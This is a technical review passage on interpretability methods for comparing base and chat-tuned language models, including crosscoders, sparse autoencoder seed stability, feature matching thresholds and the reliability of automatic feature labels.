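Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* and explained that it treats a feature as the same if it activates on the same data, even if its direction differs. This constraint is stronger than any in the psychologists' sequence, which lets the levels of the construct differ freely between groups. In exchange, the loadings are free to differ, so a researcher can compare them.

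Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model, using a crosscoder of a million features. Almost all shared features had highly aligned decoder vectors in the two models, but for a few thousand the correlation was very low or even negative. This comparison is close to a test of equal loadings, but it covers only their direction.

A crosscoder can't directly represent a change in *when* a feature fires, because both models share one strength for each feature. If only the chat model writes the apology vector before refusals, the shared strength would wrongly add that vector to the reconstruction of the base model's activations too. The crosscoder can avoid this error by using an extra feature whose base vector is zero, but that feature then looks like a concept that fine-tuning created.

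The training objective can also distort the loadings. The original objective penalises each active feature for the lengths of its two decoder vectors. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that this penalty can shrink a feature's base vector to zero even when the base model does represent the feature. The feature's contribution then ends up in ε_base.

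**Training a separate dictionary on each model** lets every part of the dictionary change, but according to *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), separately learned feature spaces "preclude direct feature comparisons". Researchers have to match the features first, and the result depends on the matching rule. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that even when the dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, two features can have identical directions and never fire together, or perpendicular directions and always fire together in the same proportion.

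The three designs can give very different descriptions of the same event. If the dictionaries were otherwise perfect, three possible changes to the apology feature would look like this:

| What fine-tuning did | Reused dictionary | Crosscoder | Separate dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated the vector by 60 degrees | Strength halves and error grows | Two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.5 | Match by firing, but probably not by direction |
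| Added the old vector before refusals | Feature also fires on refusals | Extra feature that only the chat model uses | Match by direction, partial match by firing |
| Doubled the vector's contribution on every apology | Strength doubles | Chat vector is twice as long | Strength doubles if decoder vectors have unit length |

Two studies could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model even if neither made a calculation error. Lindsey and colleagues make a similar point about the refusal case. They say a reused dictionary shows how the fine-tuned model applies existing abstractions in new contexts, while a crosscoder describes the difference in terms of abstractions specific to one model. They leave open when each description is more natural.

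### The scale problem

The last row of the table contains a problem that no amount of activation data can solve. If a researcher multiplies a decoder vector w by some number c and divides the feature's strengths by c, the rebuilt activations stay the same:

(cw) × (z / c) = wz

Suppose the feature contributes a vector of length 4 to the base model's activations on an apology, and one of length 8 to the chat model's. A researcher whose decoder vectors all have a length of 1 will report that the strength rose from 4 to 8, and would conclude that the chat model represents the apology more strongly. Another who uses a crosscoder may report a strength of 4 in both models and a decoder vector twice as long for the chat model, and would conclude that the same strength now has a larger loading. Both descriptions fit every activation equally well.

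Researchers settle this by convention. Suvorikova and colleagues, for example, give every decoder vector a length of 1 and rescale the strengths to compensate. This makes the numbers definite, but only by assuming an answer to the question of loadings versus strengths.

Anchors, the features assumed to be unchanged, help with part of the problem. Minder and colleagues observed that activations are longer overall in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B than in the base version, which also makes the chat vectors of shared features longer. Suppose most features' contributions grow by 20% and the apology feature's by 80%. If the majority are the anchors, the apology feature's contribution has grown by a factor of 1.8 / 1.2 = 1.5 relative to them. But we can't tell from the activations whether the general growth of 20% means anything.

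A longer vector may well mean nothing. Many language models rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each layer, so if everything in the stream grows by the same factor, the next layer receives almost the same input. To find out whether the extra length matters, a researcher has to measure something other than the activations being reconstructed, such as how much the model's output changes when the feature is removed.

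Cosine similarity avoids the scale problem because it ignores length, but it relies on both models using the same coordinates. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove that, under certain conditions, language models that behave identically have internal representations related by an invertible affine transformation. Such a transformation can rotate, stretch and shift the whole space. For example, rotating a toy model's two-dimensional activations by 90 degrees would not change its output if the next layer undid the rotation. But each new decoder vector would be perpendicular to the old one, so every feature would fail the metric test.

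Questionnaires don't have this problem, because researchers can read item 3 in both groups, while coordinate 3 has no content of its own. Fine-tuning at least starts from the base model's weights, so the coordinates have a common origin. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* found that activations before and after fine-tuning had very high cosine similarity, which suggests that the coordinates stay largely aligned. There is no reason to expect such alignment between two models trained independently.

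### How far does the analogy go?

Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks*, mention the psychologists' methods only to say that they "cannot be applied directly to NNs". The paper studies a different kind of invariance, which is whether a network's activations stay the same when the input image is rotated or shifted. The remark is fair for a bare network, which has no list of constructs and loadings, but a feature dictionary supplies one. The psychologists' definition of invariance then carries over, as does the logic of fixing some parameters and freeing others, though the usual test statistics mostly don't.

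Models are better test subjects than people in one respect: a researcher can give two versions exactly the same text, and no memory of the first test affects the second. Differences in the sample therefore can't explain a difference in the results. The two versions may still have different levels of the construct. They may represent the same apology with different strengths, just as two people who see the same spider may feel different amounts of fear.

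A researcher can also change the text in ways that should not affect the feature's activation. *One Language, Two Scripts* does this with Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. In Gemma models, the two versions of a sentence share no tokens but activate highly overlapping sets of features. This is evidence that features can depend on meaning rather than spelling within one model. A researcher could run the same sentences through a fine-tuned version to see whether that still holds.

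Another advantage of a dictionary is that its sparsity helps researchers tell a uniform shift from a real change. An anxiety score has no natural zero, so a uniform shift in the answers looks just like a real change in anxiety. An apology feature, however, should be inactive on most text. If fine-tuning merely shifts the activations by a constant, the feature's score rises on recipes and weather reports as well as on apologies. The researcher has to check the scores before the encoder applies its threshold or top-k rule, since a small rise may not make the feature fire.

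The number of features causes more trouble. A questionnaire has many items for each construct, whereas a dictionary has many more features than coordinates. Suvorikova and colleagues trained dictionaries with 6,144 features on GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 coordinates. Ordinary factor analysis works from averages and covariances. It cannot determine the decoder vectors, which contain over 4.7 million numbers, because 768 coordinates have only 295,296 distinct variances and covariances.

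An SAE relies on sparsity instead, which helps only under certain conditions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that reconstruction alone can't separate two features that always occur together. Nelson and colleagues show that the strengths become nearly unique if the features that occur together are distinct enough, and propose a condition that can be measured on a trained dictionary.

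The standard chi-square test also assumes that the strengths are roughly normally distributed, but a typical feature is at zero on almost every token and occasionally very high. A few unusual documents can then dominate the result. In simulations by Suvorikova and colleagues, confidence intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so in 94.5% to 95.5% of cases when the data were well behaved, but substantially less often when rare documents had a large influence.

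The opposite problem is that with millions of tokens, the chi-square test will reject equality over trivial differences. The tokens also aren't independent, since those in the same document share a topic and a style. Suvorikova and colleagues therefore resample whole documents, which gives a more realistic estimate of uncertainty. But resampling doesn't show how large a difference has to be to matter.

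A more useful measure would be how much the error on new texts rises when the two models' decoder vectors are forced to be equal. That rise should be compared with the differences between dictionaries trained on the same model with different random seeds. The result would hold only for texts like those in the test. Suvorikova and colleagues found that, even with the dictionaries fixed, the average discrepancy between the tiny model's dictionaries was 2.6% larger on stories about families than on stories about animals.

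The most serious limitation is that nobody knows the true strength of a feature. Psychologists can't observe anxiety directly either, but they can compare a questionnaire with diagnoses, behaviour and other tests. *Case Study: SAE Features* slightly overstates the difference when it argues that a dictionary is in a worse position because it constructs the features it measures. Intervening on the model can show that a direction affects its behaviour, but not whether an apology "really" has a strength of 4 or 5.

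### Agreement in place of a true value

Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, proposes a requirement that doesn't need a true value. Many machine learning models now serve as measuring instruments, and Žliobaitė calls a measurement stable if all "admissible realizations" of the learning process give equivalent readings of the same observation. An admissible realization is any variation that is supposed to measure the same thing, such as a new training run or a new sample of data. In symbols, for any two such models m₁ and m₂, any observation o and any context c in which the quantity keeps its meaning,

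m₁(o, c) ≈ m₂(o, c)

The sign ≈ allows for permissible changes of scale. Two thermometers can agree even if one shows Celsius and the other Fahrenheit. For dictionaries, two sets of strengths that differ only by a constant factor would still agree, provided the researcher treats the factor as a change of unit.

Stability differs from robustness, which is whether one model's output holds up when its input or environment changes. It also differs from accuracy, as Žliobaitė shows with a small experiment. Žliobaitė trained two linear models on an early period to estimate air temperature from partly different sets of sensors, then tested them on a later period. The models had similar average errors, similarly reliable confidence intervals and similar sensitivity to noise, so they would have passed the usual checks as interchangeable. But the gap between their readings varied systematically with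 the true temperature.

Žliobaitė takes the disagreement to mean that the procedure hasn't defined a measurement, not that one of the models is wrong, and that its output is better treated as a useful prediction. The experiment is modest evidence for such a broad claim, since it involves one dataset and two models that were deliberately given different sensors. The definition also leaves open how close two readings must be. Still, the experiment establishes that checking a single model can't reveal the problem. The same is true of checking a single dictionary, even if its reconstruction error is low.

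Dictionaries trained on one model with different random seeds clearly fit the definition of admissible realizations, because they share the data, the method and the thing to be measured. It is less clear whether the definition covers a fine-tuned model. "Apology" should give the same reading there only if the concept has survived fine-tuning, which is what the researcher wants to find out. Researchers therefore have to compare seeds first. If dictionaries trained on the base model already disagree about when an apology feature fires, a similar disagreement after fine-tuning is no evidence that the model has changed.

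## How much do features and their labels vary when the model has not changed?

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares two dictionaries trained on one unchanged model, Llama 3 8B. Both used the same data, and only the random seed, which determines a dictionary's starting weights, was different. Even so, 70% of the features in one dictionary had no close counterpart in the other. Finding the same 70% mismatch between a base model's dictionary and its chat version's would therefore not by itself show that fine-tuning had replaced most of the model's concepts. Any comparison between models has to use the mismatch between seeds as its baseline.

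### Matching two dictionaries

Researchers usually pair up features by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors. The simplest rule gives each feature its nearest counterpart in the other dictionary, but several features can then end up with the same partner. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Take features A and B from one dictionary and X and Y from another, with these similarities:

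| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.30 |

X is the nearest feature to both A and B. Pairing A with X would leave B with Y, for a total of 1.20. The Hungarian algorithm pairs A with Y and B with X, for a total of 1.65.

Paulo and Belrose ran the algorithm twice, once on the decoder vectors and once on the encoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both runs gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7. They called the rest orphans. The proportion of shared features hardly changed when they paired each feature with its nearest counterpart instead, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that the two pairing rules gave almost identical sets of matched features.

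The threshold matters more. Two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.7 are about 46 degrees apart, and about half of each one's squared length is perpendicular to the other (1 − 0.7² = 0.51). But random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so they almost never reach 0.7 by chance. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) gives their average similarity, ignoring the sign, as about 0.035 in 512 dimensions. Two features above the threshold are therefore almost certainly related, but they may not be the same feature.

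The right similarity cutoff may also depend on the model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) copied features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. For GPT-2 small, features with a similarity below 0.7 to every feature in the smaller dictionary tended to improve its reconstruction, while those above 0.7 mostly duplicated features it already had. For Gemma 2 2B, they set the cutoff at 0.4. A researcher who applies 0.7 to every model may therefore count some duplicates as missing.

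Features can be matched by both their encoder and decoder weights and still respond to different things, so matching also needs a similarity threshold. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared Gemma 2 2B dictionaries trained on small samples of activations with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, 67% of features had the same partner whether matched by encoder or decoder, but only 2% also had both similarities above 0.7. In one pair with middling similarity, one feature fired on words about cancer and other medical topics, while the other fired on mathematical expressions and code.

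### How many features survive a change of seed?

Paulo and Belrose found that two dictionaries for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared 30% of their features. For Pythia 160M, a small open model made for research, two dictionaries with about 33,000 features each shared 42%. Training more dictionaries reduced the number of unmatched features only slowly. With nine dictionaries, each trained from a different random seed, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary still had no match in any of the other eight.

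Many of these orphans had good labels. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.865. Its closest match in the other dictionary was a feature for characters embedded in longer words, with a similarity of 0.10. If the other dictionary had come from a chat model, a researcher might have concluded that fine-tuning had removed this concept.

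Gerasimov and colleagues measured the baseline for each feature separately. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and k = 64. For a feature i in one of them, they counted the other dictionaries that contained any feature with a similarity of at least 0.7:

reappearance rate of i = (number of other dictionaries with a match) / 95

Features reappeared at an average rate of about 0.75, but most were far from that average. About 52% were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

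Counting how often each feature reappears is more useful for studying fine-tuning than a single percentage for the whole dictionary. A feature's absence from a chat dictionary made in the same way is good evidence that something has changed if the feature reappeared in all 95 other dictionaries for the base model, but very weak evidence if it reappeared in half of them.

In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found that the baseline depends strongly on k. They trained dictionaries of 8,192 features on Pythia 70M with three seeds, and called a feature stable if it had a match in both of the other dictionaries. After a billion tokens, 64% of features were stable at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and 3% at k = 256. Most features in the k = 256 dictionaries never fired, but even among those that did, only about 16% were stable.

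The type of dictionary matters too. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types on the same layer of GPT-2:

| Type | Active features per token | FVU | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 62 | 0.167 | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.138 | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.108 | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.098 | 50% | 12% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.116 | 62% | 3% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.098 | 60% | 4% |

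The old ReLU dictionaries were the most reproducible but had the highest fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). JumpReLU looks like the better compromise, since it matched the best TopK dictionary's FVU with a third as many unstable features. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap between ReLU dictionaries than between TopK dictionaries, and less overlap when the dictionaries were larger.

Longer training makes features more stable, but some instability remains. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Low reconstruction error doesn't mean that the features have settled. Ghosh and colleagues' dictionaries reconstructed activations almost as well with 50 million training tokens as with 500 million. Yet only 29% of features matched the reference on the strict criterion in the BatchTopK version, which applies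 TopK's limit to a whole batch of tokens instead of to each one.

Published baselines can differ widely even for the same layer of the same model. Jedryszek and Crook also trained TopK dictionaries on layer 3 of Pythia 70M, and fewer than 2% of their features were shared across three seeds. Their criterion was stricter than Lim and colleagues' because it included the encoder directions. This doesn't fully explain the gap, because fewer than 10% of their features met the criterion on decoder vectors alone. Their dictionaries were also twice as large, and other training details may have contributed.

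Adding a penalty on large weights raised the shared fraction from 2% to about 35%. But the penalty also made about 90% of the features inactive, and the 35% covers only the remaining ones. The number of shared features less than doubled, from about 330 of 16,384 to about 600 of roughly 1,700. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from ending up with a smaller dictionary.

A study of fine-tuning needs a seed baseline from dictionaries with the same size, sparsity rule and training data as the ones it compares, because no single baseline applies to all dictionaries. The starting weights matter too. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every dictionary in Gemma Scope began from the same seed. Two of these dictionaries may match partly because they started with the same weights, so dictionaries trained from different seeds are a poor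 baseline for them.

Most of these baselines probably also overstate how well dictionaries match, because Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues each trained all their dictionaries on the same text in the same order. Lim and colleagues warn that this makes the dictionaries easier to match and say they haven't tested other orders.

### Stable features and stable subspaces

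Unstable features seem to contribute little to the dictionary on average, which makes their instability matter less. Gerasimov and colleagues compared the effects of removing stable and unstable features from the reconstruction. They removed four times as many unstable features because these fire less often, but removing stable features still did far more harm to both the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions.

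The word "substring" was more common in labels for unstable features than in labels for stable ones (39% versus 11%), while "phrase" was less common (4% versus 32%). Unstable features more often responded to word fragments, capital letters and punctuation.

But a researcher may care about a feature that contributes little on average, such as one for a rare kind of misbehaviour. Rare features are also the least reproducible. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) measured this on Pythia 160M in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*. In an earlier version of their paper, *Position*, matched features that fired fewer than about 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent ones.

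Unstable features are not simply noise, either. Gerasimov and colleagues found that they occupy fewer dimensions than stable features do, and that different seeds place them in much the same region of the activation space. What varies is how a dictionary divides up the region. Suppose that in one dictionary, four features point along four perpendicular axes. Another seed might produce these four instead:

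(½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½), (½, −½, −½, ½)

Every new vector has a similarity of 0.5 or −0.5 with every old one, so none of them match at a threshold of 0.7. Yet both sets span the same four-dimensional space, so any activation in that space is a weighted sum of the vectors in either set.

To see whether this could produce the pattern in GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 known features. Eighty could point in any direction in a 32-dimensional space, while the other 20 all lay in one plane. Dictionaries trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but features for the crowded plane had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25. This shows that the mechanism can produce unstable features but, as they acknowledge, not that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

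Comparing whole subspaces is therefore a more reliable way to tell whether the model still uses a region of its activation space. But a subspace has no label like "apology", so someone who wants to monitor one concept still needs a feature.

Lim and colleagues found that a researcher can partly predict which features are stable without training more dictionaries. For each feature, they calculated six statistics that require little compute, such as how often the feature fires and how close it lies to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. They then trained a simple classifier on these statistics to tell stable from unstable features. Given one feature of each kind, the classifier ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time. Closeness to neighbours was the best single statistic, at 82%, while firing frequency alone reached 61%.

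Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite result, that features in crowded regions would be *less* stable, and Gerasimov and colleagues' artificial plane would suggest the same. A crowded feature might pass the 0.7 threshold by matching a neighbour of its true counterpart, so Lim and colleagues compared when the features fired. The median correlation between activations was 0.90 for matched pairs and at most 0.03 for the second-best match. So the matches were real, and the relationship between crowding and instability must be less simple than the artificial example suggests.

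The classifier also worked on larger Pythia models that it was not trained on. On GPT-2 small it ranked pairs correctly 77% of the time, but only after Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics to that model. They haven't tested it on other layers or other types of dictionary.

### Is there one correct dictionary to find?

The seed results raise the question of whether training is failing to find the correct set of features or whether no such set exists. Song and colleagues are the optimists. They measure the consistency of two dictionaries by pairing the features with the Hungarian algorithm and averaging the similarities, again ignoring the sign:

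PW-MCC = (1/n) × the sum of |cosine similarity| over the n matched pairs

The pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient was about 0.80 for the best TopK dictionaries on Pythia 160M. This is compatible with Paulo and Belrose's 42% for the same model because the two numbers measure different things. An average of 0.80 could mean that every pair has a similarity of 0.80, or that 80% of pairs are identical and the rest are perpendicular. Song and colleagues also used smaller dictionaries, trained them on a different part of the model and chose the settings that gave the highest consistency.

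They argue that under ideal conditions, two TopK dictionaries must be the same apart from the order and scale of their features. The dictionaries must reconstruct the data perfectly, no two different combinations of k features can add up to the same activation, and the data must cover enough combinations. The theorem guarantees the result for a suitable set of k × C(n, k)² examples, where n is the number of features and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. For 16,384 features and k = 64, this is more than 10³⁶⁰ examples. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't show that a real dictionary, trained on about a billion tokens and with imperfect reconstruction, should be close to unique.

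Song and colleagues' experiments show that two dictionaries can both be accurate and still disagree. They created data from 80 known features and trained dictionaries with room for 160. Each dictionary matched the true features with an average similarity of 0.95, but the dictionaries matched each other at only 0.77. With spare capacity, a dictionary can contain several good approximations of one true feature, and different seeds produce different approximations.

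Leask and colleagues doubt that there is a correct set of features to find. They call a set canonical if it is unique, complete and made of parts that can't be divided further, and they argue that dictionaries don't meet the last two conditions. To test completeness, they compared dictionaries for GPT-2 small with 768 and 1,536 features. The larger one had 657 features that resembled nothing in the smaller one, including a feature for "make sure" whose nearest counterpart had a similarity of only about 0.3. Both dictionaries were for the same model, so the smaller one had left these features out. A chat model's dictionary may likewise leave out a feature that the model still has.

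The argument about divisibility starts with an imaginary model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger dictionary might have nine, one for each combination, and describe the same square with a single feature. Training rewards sparsity, so it favours the larger dictionary, even though the model has only six basic concepts.

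In the same example, a combination of two features falls almost exactly on the 0.7 threshold. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and equally strong, the vector for "blue square" has a similarity of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with each of them, so a tiny difference can change whether it counts as a match. A combination of three such features has a similarity of about 0.58 with each, so it doesn't match any of them.

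Leask and colleagues found such combinations in a real dictionary by training a second dictionary on its decoder vectors. A feature for Albert Einstein split into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E, among others. The second dictionary accounted for only 55% of the variation in the decoder vectors, but the result fits the view that a dictionary's size determines how finely it divides the model's concepts, and that no size is correct.

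Both sides could be right about different features. Common, distinct concepts seem to be found with nearly every seed, while finding rare or overlapping ones depends on the seed and the size of the dictionary. For work on fine-tuning, it matters more that a feature is reproducible than that it is a basic unit of the model, since a feature that is not a basic unit can still be a consistent measurement.

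### Does a matching direction bring the same content and effect?

Most seed studies compare only the directions of features. Lim and colleagues' correlation of 0.90 means that stable features with similar directions also tend to fire on the same tokens. The labels of such features also tend to agree. In *Position*, Song and colleagues had a language model rate the similarity of matched features' labels from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.28, while those between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.12.

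Features matched across seeds may still differ in their effect on the model's output. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested this in two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a feature from one layer and recorded how the model's output changed, then did the same with the feature's match from an autoencoder trained with another seed. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. In three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of pairs passed. When Li shuffled the matches at random, no pair passed.

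In the worst of these settings, 512 pairs had both encoder and decoder similarities above 0.7, and 208 of them still failed. Some simple geometry explains why this is unsurprising. Take two features that fire on exactly the same tokens with the same strengths, and whose decoder vectors have a length of 1 and a similarity of c. Relative to the squared length of one contribution, the squared difference between the two is

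1 + 1 − 2c

At c = 0.7 this is 0.6, well above Li's limit of 0.25, which requires c to be at least 0.875. Two features that barely pass the usual threshold therefore add noticeably different vectors to the activations, even if they fire in perfect agreement. Their effects on the output may not differ by the same amount, but Li found that this comparison at the layer predicted the result for about 99% of pairs.

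These were vision models, and Li trained the dictionaries on only 4,000 images, so the pass rates may not carry over to language models, although the geometry does. Anyone who wants to show that fine-tuning changed what a feature does should first check how much the effect differs between seeds.

### How reliable are the scores for labels?

Labels add their own variation. Psychologists call a measurement reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to. A bathroom scale that always shows 5 kilograms too much is reliable but not valid.

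van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested the reliability of the scores that researchers use to judge labels. For about 250 features in each of two models, Pythia 160M and Apertus 8B, they changed one step of the procedure at a time. They varied the collection of texts, the random sample drawn from it, the language model that wrote the label, and the wording of the label. They summarised the results with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

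ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance within features is how much one feature's score moves when the procedure changes. If every feature kept its score, the ICC would be 1. If the scores moved around so much that they revealed nothing lasting about the features, it would be about 0, and sampling error can push the estimate slightly below that. van der Ben and colleagues call values under 0.5 poor and values from 0.75 good. In each cell below, the first number is for Pythia and the second for Apertus:

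| What they changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Random sample | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Model writing the label | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

The low values for the random sample are the most worrying, because the choice of sample should make no difference. When labels were scored by simulation or detection, the ten best-labelled features in one sample overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as two random sets of ten would. The low values for the collection of texts are less worrying, since a feature for Python code may deserve different scores on Wikipedia and on GitHub. But van der Ben and colleagues found poor agreement even between two collections of general web text.

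Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of dictionary did. For simulation on Pythia, the random sample alone explained 59% of the variance, and the type of dictionary less than 7%.

A low ICC can also arise because the features are all about equally well labelled, which leaves little variance between them. This may partly explain why fuzzing has such a low ICC here, even though Paulo and colleagues found that it agreed best with human raters. Averages over many features were also much steadier than individual scores. For Pythia, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text.

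But averages are little help to someone who relies on one feature. Suppose the label "apology" scores 0.80 on the base model and 0.65 on the chat model. The feature may now fire on other things, or the second set of texts may have lowered the score by chance. To find out which, the researcher needs to score the label on several random samples of text for each model and check whether the gap between the models is larger than the spread within each one.

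### Do the labels describe what the features respond to?

A label can have a high, reliable score without being valid. Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Hardly any features were stable across seeds, but labels could still get high detection scores. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable? (2026)* cites work by Korznikov and colleagues in which dictionaries of random features scored as well as trained ones on automatic labelling.

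*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey of the field, treats a feature's label as a hypothesis and recommends testing it on new examples and on "hard negatives", texts that resemble the concept but aren't instances of it. For a feature labeled "apology", the phrase "a sorry excuse for a car" would be a hard negative. If the feature fires on it, "the word sorry" may be a better label.

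In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of test to the claim that some features represent reasoning. Several research groups had made this claim about features that fire more strongly on worked-out reasoning than on ordinary text. Ma and colleagues selected the 100 features with the largest such difference in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They then inserted into ordinary text a few of the words or short phrases on which each feature fired most strongly.

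This was enough to raise the activation of 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination. These figures include small effects. In the 14 combinations that the main results break down, 23% to 66% of the features showed a large effect, meaning their average activation rose by at least 0.8 standard deviations.

Ma and colleagues looked more closely at 248 of the features that didn't respond to the inserted words. They used Gemini 3 Pro to propose what each feature detected and look for counterexamples to its "reasoning" label. Gemini wrote texts without any reasoning that activated the feature at more than half its maximum, and paraphrased real reasoning until the activation fell below 5% of the maximum. None of the 248 passed as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to stock openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

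The test is hard to pass because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and a feature that tracks reasoning most of the time could still fail. Ma and colleagues point out that a model may represent reasoning across many features at once, which their method would miss. The result is therefore evidence against the labels of these individual features, but it doesn't show that the model lacks a representation of reasoning.

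They suggest why sparse dictionaries might favour such cues. Suppose an activation on a piece of reasoning has two parts of equal length. One is a cue like "wait", which always adds 3 units along the same direction. The other is the reasoning itself, which takes a different form each time and adds 0.3 units along each of 100 other directions, for a total length of √(100 × 0.3²) = 3. If the sparsity penalty subtracts 0.5 from every strength and sets negative results to zero, the cue keeps 2.5 units and all 100 reasoning components become zero.

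A wrong label like this is especially troublesome after fine-tuning. A developer might train a model to explain things like a patient tutor, so that it often writes "Let's break this down". The "reasoning" feature would then fire more often, though its direction, content and effect could be the same as before. A researcher could correctly conclude that the feature had not changed but wrongly report that the model now reasons more.

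## What happens when the old dictionary is applied to the fine-tuned model?

Reusing one dictionary on both models avoids the seed problem. The features keep their index numbers, directions and thresholds, so any difference in how strongly they fire must come from the models' activations. Researchers have tried this on more than a dozen pairs of models, mostly measuring how well the old dictionary reconstructs the new activations and whether the same features fire.

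### How well does the old dictionary rebuild the new activations?

The first tests, in 2024, used dictionaries for a middle layer of each of three base models. For Mistral 7B and the much smaller Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the old dictionary worked almost as well on the chat version as one trained on that version. Mistral's chat model predicted the next token about equally well with either dictionary spliced in, although the old one used more features per token. For the first-generation Gemma 2B, the old dictionary failed, probably because fine-tuning had changed that model's weights by an unusually large amount.

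Even on Mistral and Qwen, the old dictionary couldn't reconstruct a few extremely long activation vectors, mostly those for the marker at the start of a text or for early line breaks. They came from less than 1% of tokens, but one bad reconstruction can make the predictions much worse for the rest of the text, so the researchers left them out of most comparisons.

A rise in error can come from the model or from the text it is processing. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, separated the two. They trained TopK dictionaries on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths in each. Every dictionary had 65,536 features, with 100 active per token, and learned from 2 billion tokens of ordinary web text. They then measured the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) in three settings:

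- the base model reading web text
- the base model reading chat conversations
- the chat model reading chat conversations

Changing only the text, from the first setting to the second, raised FVU by about 5%. Changing only the model, from the second to the third, raised it by another 2–3%. So most of the loss came from the new kind of text rather than from fine-tuning. The reused dictionaries still did about 9% worse than dictionaries trained on the chat models, even though those used only a quarter as many training tokens. The Qwen2.5 models showed almost no loss in any setting. Galichin and colleagues think this is because Qwen's base models had already been trained on many conversations.

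Their layers lie between roughly 35% and 75% of the way through each model, and other studies found the worst results in later layers. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested Dream 7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in a text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. At five of the six depths, the base dictionary behaved almost identically in the instruction-tuned model to a dictionary trained on that model, but at the deepest layer the base dictionary did not transfer.

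*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reused a dictionary trained on the last layer of Qwen3 1.7B. On the chat version, it explained only 50% of the variance. An earlier check had given 82%, but it used activations from four layers before the last, which the dictionary wasn't trained on. Since a dictionary can score well even on activations from the wrong layer, good reconstruction isn't enough to show that its labels are right.

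The old dictionary fails most severely on CLIP, a vision model that learns to match images with captions and can then classify images it wasn't specifically trained on. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) trained a dictionary on the original model's image vectors and applied it after fine-tuning on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also measured how many of the original features were still in use, and centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two models arrange the same images relative to each other and is 1 if the arrangements are identical apart from rotation and overall scale.

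| Model | CKA with original | FVU | Feature overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 0.40 | 1.28 | 0.19 |
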